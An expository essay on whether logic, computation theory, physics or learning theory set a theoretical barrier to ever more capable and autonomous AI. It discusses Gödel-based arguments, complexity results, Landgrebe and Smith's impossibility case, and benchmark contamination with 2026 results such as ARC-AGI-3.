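# Is There a Theoretical Barrier to Ever More Powerful and Autonomous AI?

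## What would count as a theoretical barrier?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning a delivery route. AI systems have improved quickly for more than a decade, and developers now give them longer jobs with less supervision. How far this progress can go depends partly on money, chips and electricity. Some writers think that logic, mathematics or physics also makes it impossible for machines to become as able as people, or to go much beyond them.

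A theoretical barrier is a limit that follows from logic, mathematics or physics and that no engineering, money or time can remove. For example, the laws of thermodynamics rule out a perpetual motion machine, however large the budget. A practical bottleneck, such as cost, scarce data, a shortage of power or slow experiments, can delay progress for decades or even halt it, but no law makes it permanent, and people sometimes find a way around it.

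Arguments about barriers often run four different claims together:

- AI cannot reach human level.
- AI can reach human level but cannot pass it.
- AI has some ceiling, possibly far above human level.
- Progress will slow or stop for practical reasons.

Evidence for one kind of barrier may not be evidence for another. Hardly anyone disputes that there is a ceiling, since no computer can send signals faster than light, but that leaves a lot of room above the most intelligent person. A forecast that developers will run short of training data is useful for planning the next few years, but it isn't evidence about what is possible. Anyone who claims that AI will match people and then stop improving needs a specific reason why the limit would fall at human level.

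*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A theoretical barrier could lie between those two levels or above both.

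### Capability and autonomy

A barrier might also limit either capability or autonomy. Capability is how well a system performs across a range of tasks, and autonomy is how long and how independently it pursues a goal. Researchers often measure autonomy by a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system can have much more of one than the other. A thermostat runs for years unaided but only controls temperature, while a system that answers questions very well might lose track of any job that lasts a week.

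It can be hard to judge both capability and autonomy from one achievement. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which he said had "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. The proof shows extraordinary capability in one field, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy because a specialist had worked alongside the model for months. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

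Capability can be expressed as a single number only once somebody has chosen the tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a system's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within stated limits on computation, memory, time and other resources. A system that qualifies as general may no longer qualify if the distribution changes slightly. So nobody can prove or refute the claim that "AI can never be generally intelligent" until the tasks and limits are specified. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide, averages performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real programs can approach it from below, and nothing in the definition makes the human level a limit.

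### What algorithms can and cannot do

Several proposed barriers come from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Given enough time, it can run any algorithm (a finite list of exact instructions) that a modern computer can. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a definite procedure. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "definite procedure" is an informal idea. A stronger version holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, which would include the workings of a brain. Genewein and colleagues call this stronger version a widely accepted conjecture, and note that the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it.

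Some well-defined problems have no algorithm that solves them. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. We could then write a program that takes another program's text, uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. If we run this new program on its own text, the checker's answer is wrong whatever it is, so no such checker can exist. The proof does not rule out checkers that are right about a great many programs.

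Other problems have algorithms that take far too long. Computer scientists put a yes-or-no problem in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about forty trillion years on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

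The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of a "yes" can be checked quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but no known method finds such a group significantly faster than trying all the possible groups. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Tens of thousands of practical problems are NP-complete, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Most researchers believe that none does (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

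Many claims about intractability are also conjectures, and conjectures can fail. Since 1999 many researchers had worked from the exponential time hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a long list of simple conditions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. Fortnow had not checked the proof when he wrote Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but he thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that the hypothesis's two originators are helping to organise an independent review. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, and Fortnow points out that it doesn't help with some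 other famous hard problems. He adds that results researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true. Those results now need another argument, and so would any barrier to AI based on the hypothesis.

P versus NP remains open. In November the same two companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, whereas Fortnow tells his readers not to expect one soon. Such a proof would probably change little for the prospects of AI, since nearly everyone in the field already assumes that P ≠ NP.

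### From language model to agent

Most of the systems at issue are built on large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers start with random parameters. They feed the network a passage, compare its probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to raise that token's probability. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, which relates each token to the ones before it.

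Predicting text is only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, developers set the model problems, score its answers and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text they can use as working memory, before they answer.

A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop. Ordinary software reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, such as running a program or opening a web page, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the job is done or the budget runs out. So a limit on what the model can compute in one pass may not apply to the agent, which can make thousands of passes, save notes to disk and run other programs.

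### Where the proposed barriers come from

People have been proposing barriers for about as long as there have been computers. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines, including one based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and another based on the idea that no set of rules could cover everything a person does. The philosopher John Lucas revived the Gödel objection in 1961, and Penrose did so again in 1989. Hubert Dreyfus developed the objection about rules, arguing that expertise depends on fast intuition that formal instructions would never capture. In the early 1970s, the theory of NP-completeness gave sceptics another argument, that the number of possibilities a machine must search explodes as problems grow. Since the rise of language models, proposed barriers have centred on the transformer itself and on the errors that agents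 make over long tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, written inside one of the companies trying to build advanced AI, now includes a table of fundamental limits on superintelligence.

DeepMind's table has six rows: fundamental physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance about the world, complexity theory and logic. The barriers people have proposed come from a slightly different set of sources.

| Origin | Argument for a barrier | In DeepMind's table? |
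|---|---|---|
| Logic | Some truths have no proof within a given formal system, and some problems have no algorithm | Yes |
| Complexity | Some solvable problems take more steps than any computer could ever perform | Yes |
| Learning theory | Finding a generally able system from data may itself be intractable | No |
| Architecture | Transformers cannot carry out certain computations | No |
| Reliability | Small chances of error at each step add up to near-certain failure on long tasks | No |
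| Physics | Energy, heat and the speed of light cap the amount of computation | Yes |
| Predictability of the world | Measurements are imprecise, and experiments and building work take time | Yes, in three rows |

The three origins without a row all concern how people build AI now. Along with the argument from Gödel, they are the ones that could stop AI near its present ability. The limits in DeepMind's table would bind any superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues say they help little in predicting whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

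### Four tests for a limit theorem

A limit theorem is a proof that no system of a given kind can do a particular thing. Such a proof can be correct and still have no bearing on whether AI will overtake people. Four questions help determine whether a theorem is relevant.

A limit that people and machines share cannot by itself keep machines less capable than people. For example, no algorithm solves the halting problem, but mathematicians have no general method for it either. A sceptic who cites it as a barrier to machines matching people has to hold, as Penrose does, that human thought does something no Turing machine can do.

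It also matters whether a proposed barrier concerns worst cases or typical ones. A worst-case result is about the hardest instances of a problem, which may be rare or of no interest. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. Even so, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and how researchers had proved by June that no tour could be shorter by even a hundredth of one percent. Proving that the tour was exactly the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, but the tour would have been good enough for a delivery company on the day it was found. Fortnow argues more broadly in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from codebreaking, the world is running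 out of practical problems for which anyone still needs P = NP.

One test of a proposed barrier is how high it is. A bound on computation a billion times above the capacity of today's largest machines is real, but irrelevant to whether AI will surpass people. Applying this test requires numbers, which arguments for a barrier often lack.

A theoretical barrier to AI would have to apply to all machines, not just one design. If a theorem applies only to transformers, engineers can work around it by adding a tool or a memory, or by trying another kind of network. This may be slow and expensive, but the limit is then a practical bottleneck.

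Chess is a good case for trying these tests. Under the usual way of extending the rules to an n by n board, mathematicians have proved that the number of steps needed to work out who wins from a given position grows faster than any polynomial in n. The proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and it applies to every machine and to people as well. But it concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, and it limits only perfect play, which no human champion comes near. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Howlett, *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*), and programs on ordinary computers now beat every grandmaster without playing perfectly. As Genewein and colleagues observe, brute-force search fails even in chess, and the gains came from better ways of judging positions and deciding which moves to examine. Chess is a favourable example because it has fixed rules, a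 clear winner and unlimited practice, so it doesn't prove that business or biology will go the same way. It does show that machines can reach a superhuman level at a problem that is intractable in general.

Majumdar offers a newer theorem that no computable procedure can accept every generally intelligent system and reject all others. This too covers every design, and it applies to human examiners who follow a procedure. It rules out a perfect test for all possible systems, but there could still be good evidence about a particular one. The theorem restricts what anyone can verify about a system and puts no limit on what the system can do. It therefore matters a good deal to people who must decide whether to trust a powerful AI, but gives them no reason to expect the AI to be weak.

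## Why think machines can match and surpass human ability?

The simplest reason to think that a machine could match human ability is that a physical object already does. A brain is about a kilogram and a half of ordinary matter, and nobody has caught one breaking the laws that govern everything else. If those laws allow one arrangement of atoms to prove theorems and negotiate contracts, they may well allow others. As an existence argument, the idea has three premises:

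- Human abilities come from the brain and body, which are physical systems.
- A computer could simulate any finite physical system as precisely as we like.
- A precise enough simulation of a person would respond to questions and problems as that person would.

It follows that some computer program could do whatever mental work a person can do.

Most people who argue about AGI accept that human beings are physical. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who hold in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, describe their position as a version of strict materialism. The premise about responses is also fairly safe as long as the subject is capability. The objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet doesn't apply here, because a simulated calculator gives the right sum, and a valid proof would still be valid if a simulated mathematician wrote it. The argument doesn't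 depend on whether the simulation would have any experiences.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about simulation. This premise comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. His proposal, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is a version of the stronger Church–Turing thesis, which covers physical processes. An ordinary digital computer cannot reproduce quantum systems exactly, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. Physicists describe an isolated quantum system by its Hamiltonian, H, a mathematical expression for its energy. They calculate the system's state after a time t by applying the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature, to its initial state. On this view, what a brain will do next can be calculated, though the calculation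 would be extremely large.

The principle is still a conjecture, and Penrose disputes it. If he is right that brains use physical processes that no computer can simulate, the argument fails for digital computers, although engineers might still build some other device that uses the same physics.

Even if every premise is true, the existence argument rebuts only the claim that no machine could ever reach human level. It provides neither a method for building such a machine nor a date by which one will exist. People knew from watching birds that something heavier than air could fly, thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Simulating a brain particle by particle would take too much computation to be practical, and how much a coarser simulation would need is a question about physical limits.

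### Going past human level

A machine that simulated one competent engineer would be hard to keep at that level, because its owners could buy faster chips or run more copies. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a mind that is faster than ours, a collective of minds that outperforms any existing group, and a mind that thinks better than ours. Once software has the ability, speeding it up or running more copies takes little extra work.

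Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital systems have over biological ones. Language models already take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. With more computing power, a system can run faster or try more approaches in parallel, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Operators can move it to better hardware, copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or restart the copies as demand changes. A hospital needs years to train another excellent radiologist, but if it had a program that read scans as well, it could run a thousand copies within hours if it could pay for the computers. Copies of one model can also pool their experience directly, by averaging the adjustments that each would make to its parameters.

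All these advantages grow with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau near human level, at least if we count collectives of AI systems. Diminishing returns or hard limits on computation might determine where it does plateau. They also mention some disadvantages of digital systems. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and software needs converters to interact with the physical world. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines with fast connections may never need to. Training on human text seems to give models some of our abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether it gives them enough. More copies may not help either, because if one system cannot solve a problem, its copies may all fail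 too.

Google DeepMind plans on the assumption that AI will surpass people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving at a task once it equals the most capable human. They support it with three claims.

One reason is that AI already outperforms every human at several tasks. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a gap of 761 points gives the program about 98.8% of the available points. This figure is approximate because programs and people earn their ratings against separate pools of opponents, but nobody doubts that the program would win. Shah and colleagues add Go, shogi, the quiz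 show *Jeopardy!* and the prediction of a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, at which the program AlphaFold is more accurate than any scientist. These examples show that AI can surpass human ability at some tasks, but most of them are games, so they don't show how many other tasks this applies to.

Their next claim, that AI systems are becoming more general, helps fill that gap. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 2024 a single language model, OpenAI's o1, reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad, and exceeded PhD-level accuracy on graduate science questions. Newer general-purpose models have since gone well past those results.

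Finally, Shah and colleagues say they know of no principled argument that AI would stop improving at parity with the best humans. They admit that their evidence is "somewhat anecdotal", since it is mainly that they looked for such an argument and didn't find one. That evidence depends on how well they searched, and they work for a company that is trying to build AGI. But they also have a reason to doubt that AI would stop there, which is that the programs that surpassed people at Go and at predicting protein structure work quite differently from people, so it would be a coincidence if they ran into the same limits.

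Reinforcement learning can take a language model past the people whose writing it learned to imitate, wherever a computer can check the answer, as it can for proofs and a lot of code. This matters because perhaps the best argument for a barrier in principle is that models trained to imitate human text should end up about as good as the writers. That argument would be convincing if training stopped at imitation. The first program to beat the top Go players started from human games, but later versions reached that level purely by playing against themselves. Human ability may be harder to surpass where the only available check is somebody's opinion.

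Human experts have a similar problem. Sotala cites research finding that chess masters, weather forecasters and test pilots are good at their jobs, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists are much less so, largely because they don't get the quick, clear feedback that the first group does. Faster thinking would not by itself give an AI the missing feedback. But the fields with poor feedback are also the ones where human performance is easiest to beat.

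### Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their paper of October 2026 restates the case and answers critics. They argue that a computer runs algorithms and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so a machine, however fast, can reproduce only behaviour for which somebody has an adequate model. Such models exist for what they call logic systems, which follow explicit equations. They think none can exist for complex systems such as organisms and the societies they form. In a complex system the parts keep affecting one another, energy keeps flowing through, and even the range of possible states changes over time.

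The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one case, followed for long enough, has the same average as many cases taken together. For example, one person who rolls a die a million times gets about the same average, 3.5, as a million people who each roll once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether to multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. Players' average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is over $13,000, but the typical player ends up with 52 cents. A few players win enormous amounts, which raises the average, and only about one player in seven finishes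 ahead.

So the average for a group can be a terrible guide to what will happen to one member. Landgrebe and Smith see the same problem in machine learning. Developers adjust a model until it makes few errors on a sample. Statistical theory then guarantees few errors on new examples if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. Once the model is in use, people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so the distribution no longer matches the one used in training and the guarantee no longer applies. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of human behaviour could ever be adequate.

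The statistical argument is right that a model has no guarantee of doing well on unfamiliar material, but that doesn't make success impossible. Language models sometimes cope with such material and sometimes fail badly, and this theory can't predict which will happen. People also have no guarantee of doing well when they change careers or move abroad.

The gamble is also an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They acknowledge that real complex systems are not so simple, but then non-ergodicity alone cannot put a brain beyond modelling. They also need the claim that complex systems have no regular patterns for a model to find. Genewein and colleagues note that the theory of AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, doesn't assume ergodicity. It covers changing environments,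 including ones that contain other intelligent beings, as long as a computer could in principle simulate those environments. The theory doesn't provide a usable design, but it does describe intelligent behaviour in non-ergodic worlds mathematically.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing against a popular argument for AGI that relies on universal approximation theorems. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Some enthusiasts infer that a big enough network could learn to be intelligent. But the theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. The theorem also applies to one fixed function over a fixed range of inputs, which does not describe a human life well.

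They also raise several objections to the existence argument. Applying Deutsch's principle to a brain would require its Hamiltonian and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all of that. Even an exact simulation would only reproduce the course of one brain, without predicting the open environment around it.

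The measurement problem surely rules out copying a particular person atom by atom with any foreseeable technology. But a person's abilities cannot depend on the exact state of every particle, since that state never repeats and the abilities persist. People cannot predict an open environment either, and Landgrebe and Smith still count them as intelligent. They accept that a brain might be simulable in principle, and describe their thesis as the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". That is a practical bottleneck unless they can show that nobody will ever obtain the models.

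### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) pressed this point in reply to the first edition of the book. William Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He separates an "epistemic cannot" (we know of no mathematics that models complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (there can be no such mathematics). Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version and compare it to the halting problem, but they have no comparable proof. On Rapaport's reading, they offer a long survey of current methods that fall short and appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. One of the textbooks on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite even describes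 such systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport also doubts that engineers need a model of the brain. One of the book's premises is that emulating the human neurocognitive system in software is the only way to build human-level intelligence. This conflates reproducing how a brain gets its results with getting equally good results by any means available. For individual abilities, the history of AI supports Rapaport. For example, a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess without modeling his brain. There is also no generic brain to copy. Human abilities vary widely, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within that range.

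A machine's model of the world may not need to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so it makes more sense to compare how many serious accidents each has. Rapaport thinks a model may even need to be incomplete, because a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares the book's argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which doesn't rule out getting there by rocket.

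None of this shows that AGI is possible, let alone close. Rapaport thought in 2023 that language models only appeared to understand, and that they would need to be combined with older, rule-based kinds of AI. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess has stable rules, whereas by intelligence they mean responding well to a situation without any preparation. But because they are materialists, it is hard for them to argue from this that AGI is impossible. If brains respond well by physical means, then some physical mechanism makes this possible, and evolution produced it without using equations.

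Language is a fairer test than chess, because Landgrebe and Smith have always treated conversation as a product of complex systems. In their book, they argued that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although their developers have no equations for how conversations go. The models still make mistakes that an attentive person would not, but the book's argument gave no reason to expect them to get this far. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith classify language models as partial models of a complex system. If partial models can do this much, it matters less that complete ones can't be built.

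### Do the test scores measure ability?

Landgrebe and Smith think bad measurement accounts for much of AI's apparent progress. Most of the evidence for progress comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule. If the problems and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then score well by recalling the answers.

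Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, on which leading models scored close to 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

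Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The audit is therefore a good reason to stop trusting SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show whether the models' true ability was above or below the reported figure. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private commercial code, leading models scored roughly 23% at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the newer problems are deliberately longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how large a part.

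Other evidence also suggests that the worry is reasonable. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess what the hidden options were, which is hard to do without having seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

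Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. But they predict that machines will fail tests that developers cannot train on and that examiners constantly renew, because machines cannot cope with token sequences that were absent from their training material.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to the kind of test they ask for. An AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions and infer the rules and goals (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The foundation tries to keep learned facts from helping. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on earlier tests in the series, describes tasks that rely on "core knowledge", which children typically acquire before age four. Official scores come from a semi-private set of games that the foundation does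 not publish.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and kept track of events in its own shorthand.

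The harness matters a good deal here. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this is the software around a model, which controls what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. With a different harness, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, the same model scored 99.9%. The set-up also had more to do with some earlier failures than it seemed. OpenAI reports in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been losing all its private reasoning after every action. Still, changing the two settings made a threefold difference, while the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is more than a hundredfold.

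Leaked answers are a poor explanation for a rise of that size. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's servers, so the company could in theory keep them. But that would be deliberate cheating, unlike collecting a public test along with the rest of the internet. Practice is more likely to have helped. ARC Prize publishes some demonstration games, and a developer could make many more in the same style. Astra would then have trained on this type of puzzle, but it would still have had to work out the rules of each new game.

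The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation offers more specific praise on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, for the model's ability to solve novel environments and its efficiency in learning to do so. That is impressive but less than AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond at once to every move. A high score on them is little evidence of how the model would perform in a job where the goal is vague and the consequences of a decision take a year to appear.

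Recall is even less likely to explain an AI's solution to an open problem in mathematics, because there was no known answer to leak into its training material. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. They also mention AI runs that produced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an external force is added. Another example is a proposed proof, in a form that Lean can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. A new proof is a sequence of tokens that was absent from the training material, so the prediction looks false as Landgrebe and Smith worded it.

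These results don't refute their broader thesis, since mathematics is about as far from a complex system as a subject can get. Companies also choose which results to announce. A list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts, and it may not be clear how much a mathematician contributed.

Software is a little closer to ordinary work. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-generated code for high error rates and outages, but they accept that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. So they disagree with the optimists largely about autonomy, meaning whether such a system could keep working well without reviewers in surroundings nobody had prepared it for.

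## Do Gödel's theorem and uncomputable problems limit machines more than people?

Landgrebe and Smith have no theorem behind their claim, but other critics of AI start from an undisputed one, the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's theorem states that for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check, there is a statement about numbers that the system can neither prove nor refute.

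Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula, and every sequence of formulas, its own code number. The relation "this sequence is a proof of that formula" then becomes a relation between two numbers, and the system can reason about it like any other piece of arithmetic. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has one, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since that is all G claims, G is true. A system that proves only truths cannot refute G either. (J. Barkley Rosser later showed, with a slightly different sentence, that consistency alone is enough.)

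The system can carry out most of this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G is true". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### The argument that minds are not machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind. His argument has four steps:

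- A machine is a concrete version of a formal system.
- If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
- A person can see that this sentence is true.
- The same goes for every machine, so no machine can do everything that a mind can.

If the Lucas-Penrose argument is right, no one could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Looking back on his original paper, Lucas (2003) admitted that Turing's halting theorem would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to computers. He preferred Gödel's theorem because it also gave him a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that we can see is true.

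Penrose applied the idea to mathematicians in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose all their methods for establishing truths amount to one algorithm, and they know this algorithm is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. They could then write down its Gödel sentence and know it was true, although the algorithm could never establish it. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians don't use an algorithm they could know to be sound.

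Penrose gave a subtler version of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A mathematician supposes that she is a particular formal system, F. Because she trusts her own methods, she infers that F is sound and would remain sound with the assumption "I am F" added. She can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true, though the system cannot prove it. But she reached this conclusion using only her own methods and the added assumption, which are all the enlarged system contains, so the system should be able to prove the sentence. Penrose took this contradiction to show that she is not F.

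### How does the person know?

A person can see that G is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, they can conclude from Gödel's theorem only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. We can be confident that some simple systems are consistent. But a system that could do everything a mathematician can do would be enormous, and nobody knows how to check that such a system never leads to a contradiction.

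People aren't good at spotting inconsistency, even in systems they have written down themselves. Gottlob Frege spent much of his career building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that one of his axioms led to a contradiction. Penrose answers such examples by arguing that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so only the conclusions they regard as unassailable should count. But a machine can revise its conclusions too. And if the argument is about an ideal mathematician who corrects every mistake, it supports few conclusions about real mathematicians.

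People can't survey their own reasoning either. A person's brain might implement a sound algorithm that is too complicated for that person to recognise, and they could then never write down the Gödel sentence that is supposed to prove them superior. The 1994 version has the same problem, because the mathematician still has to know that her own methods are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming she knows this leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. If so, she should give up that assumption rather than the idea that she is a machine.

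Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve. He favoured the first option but didn't claim that his theorem proved it.

Lucas's argument against machines can also easily be applied to a person. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Some of his defenders replied that he can understand why he cannot consistently assert it and so recognise that it is true. Perhaps he can, but even if he cannot, it would be odd to conclude that he is less intelligent than his readers. An early reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), said that his argument "looks rather like a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

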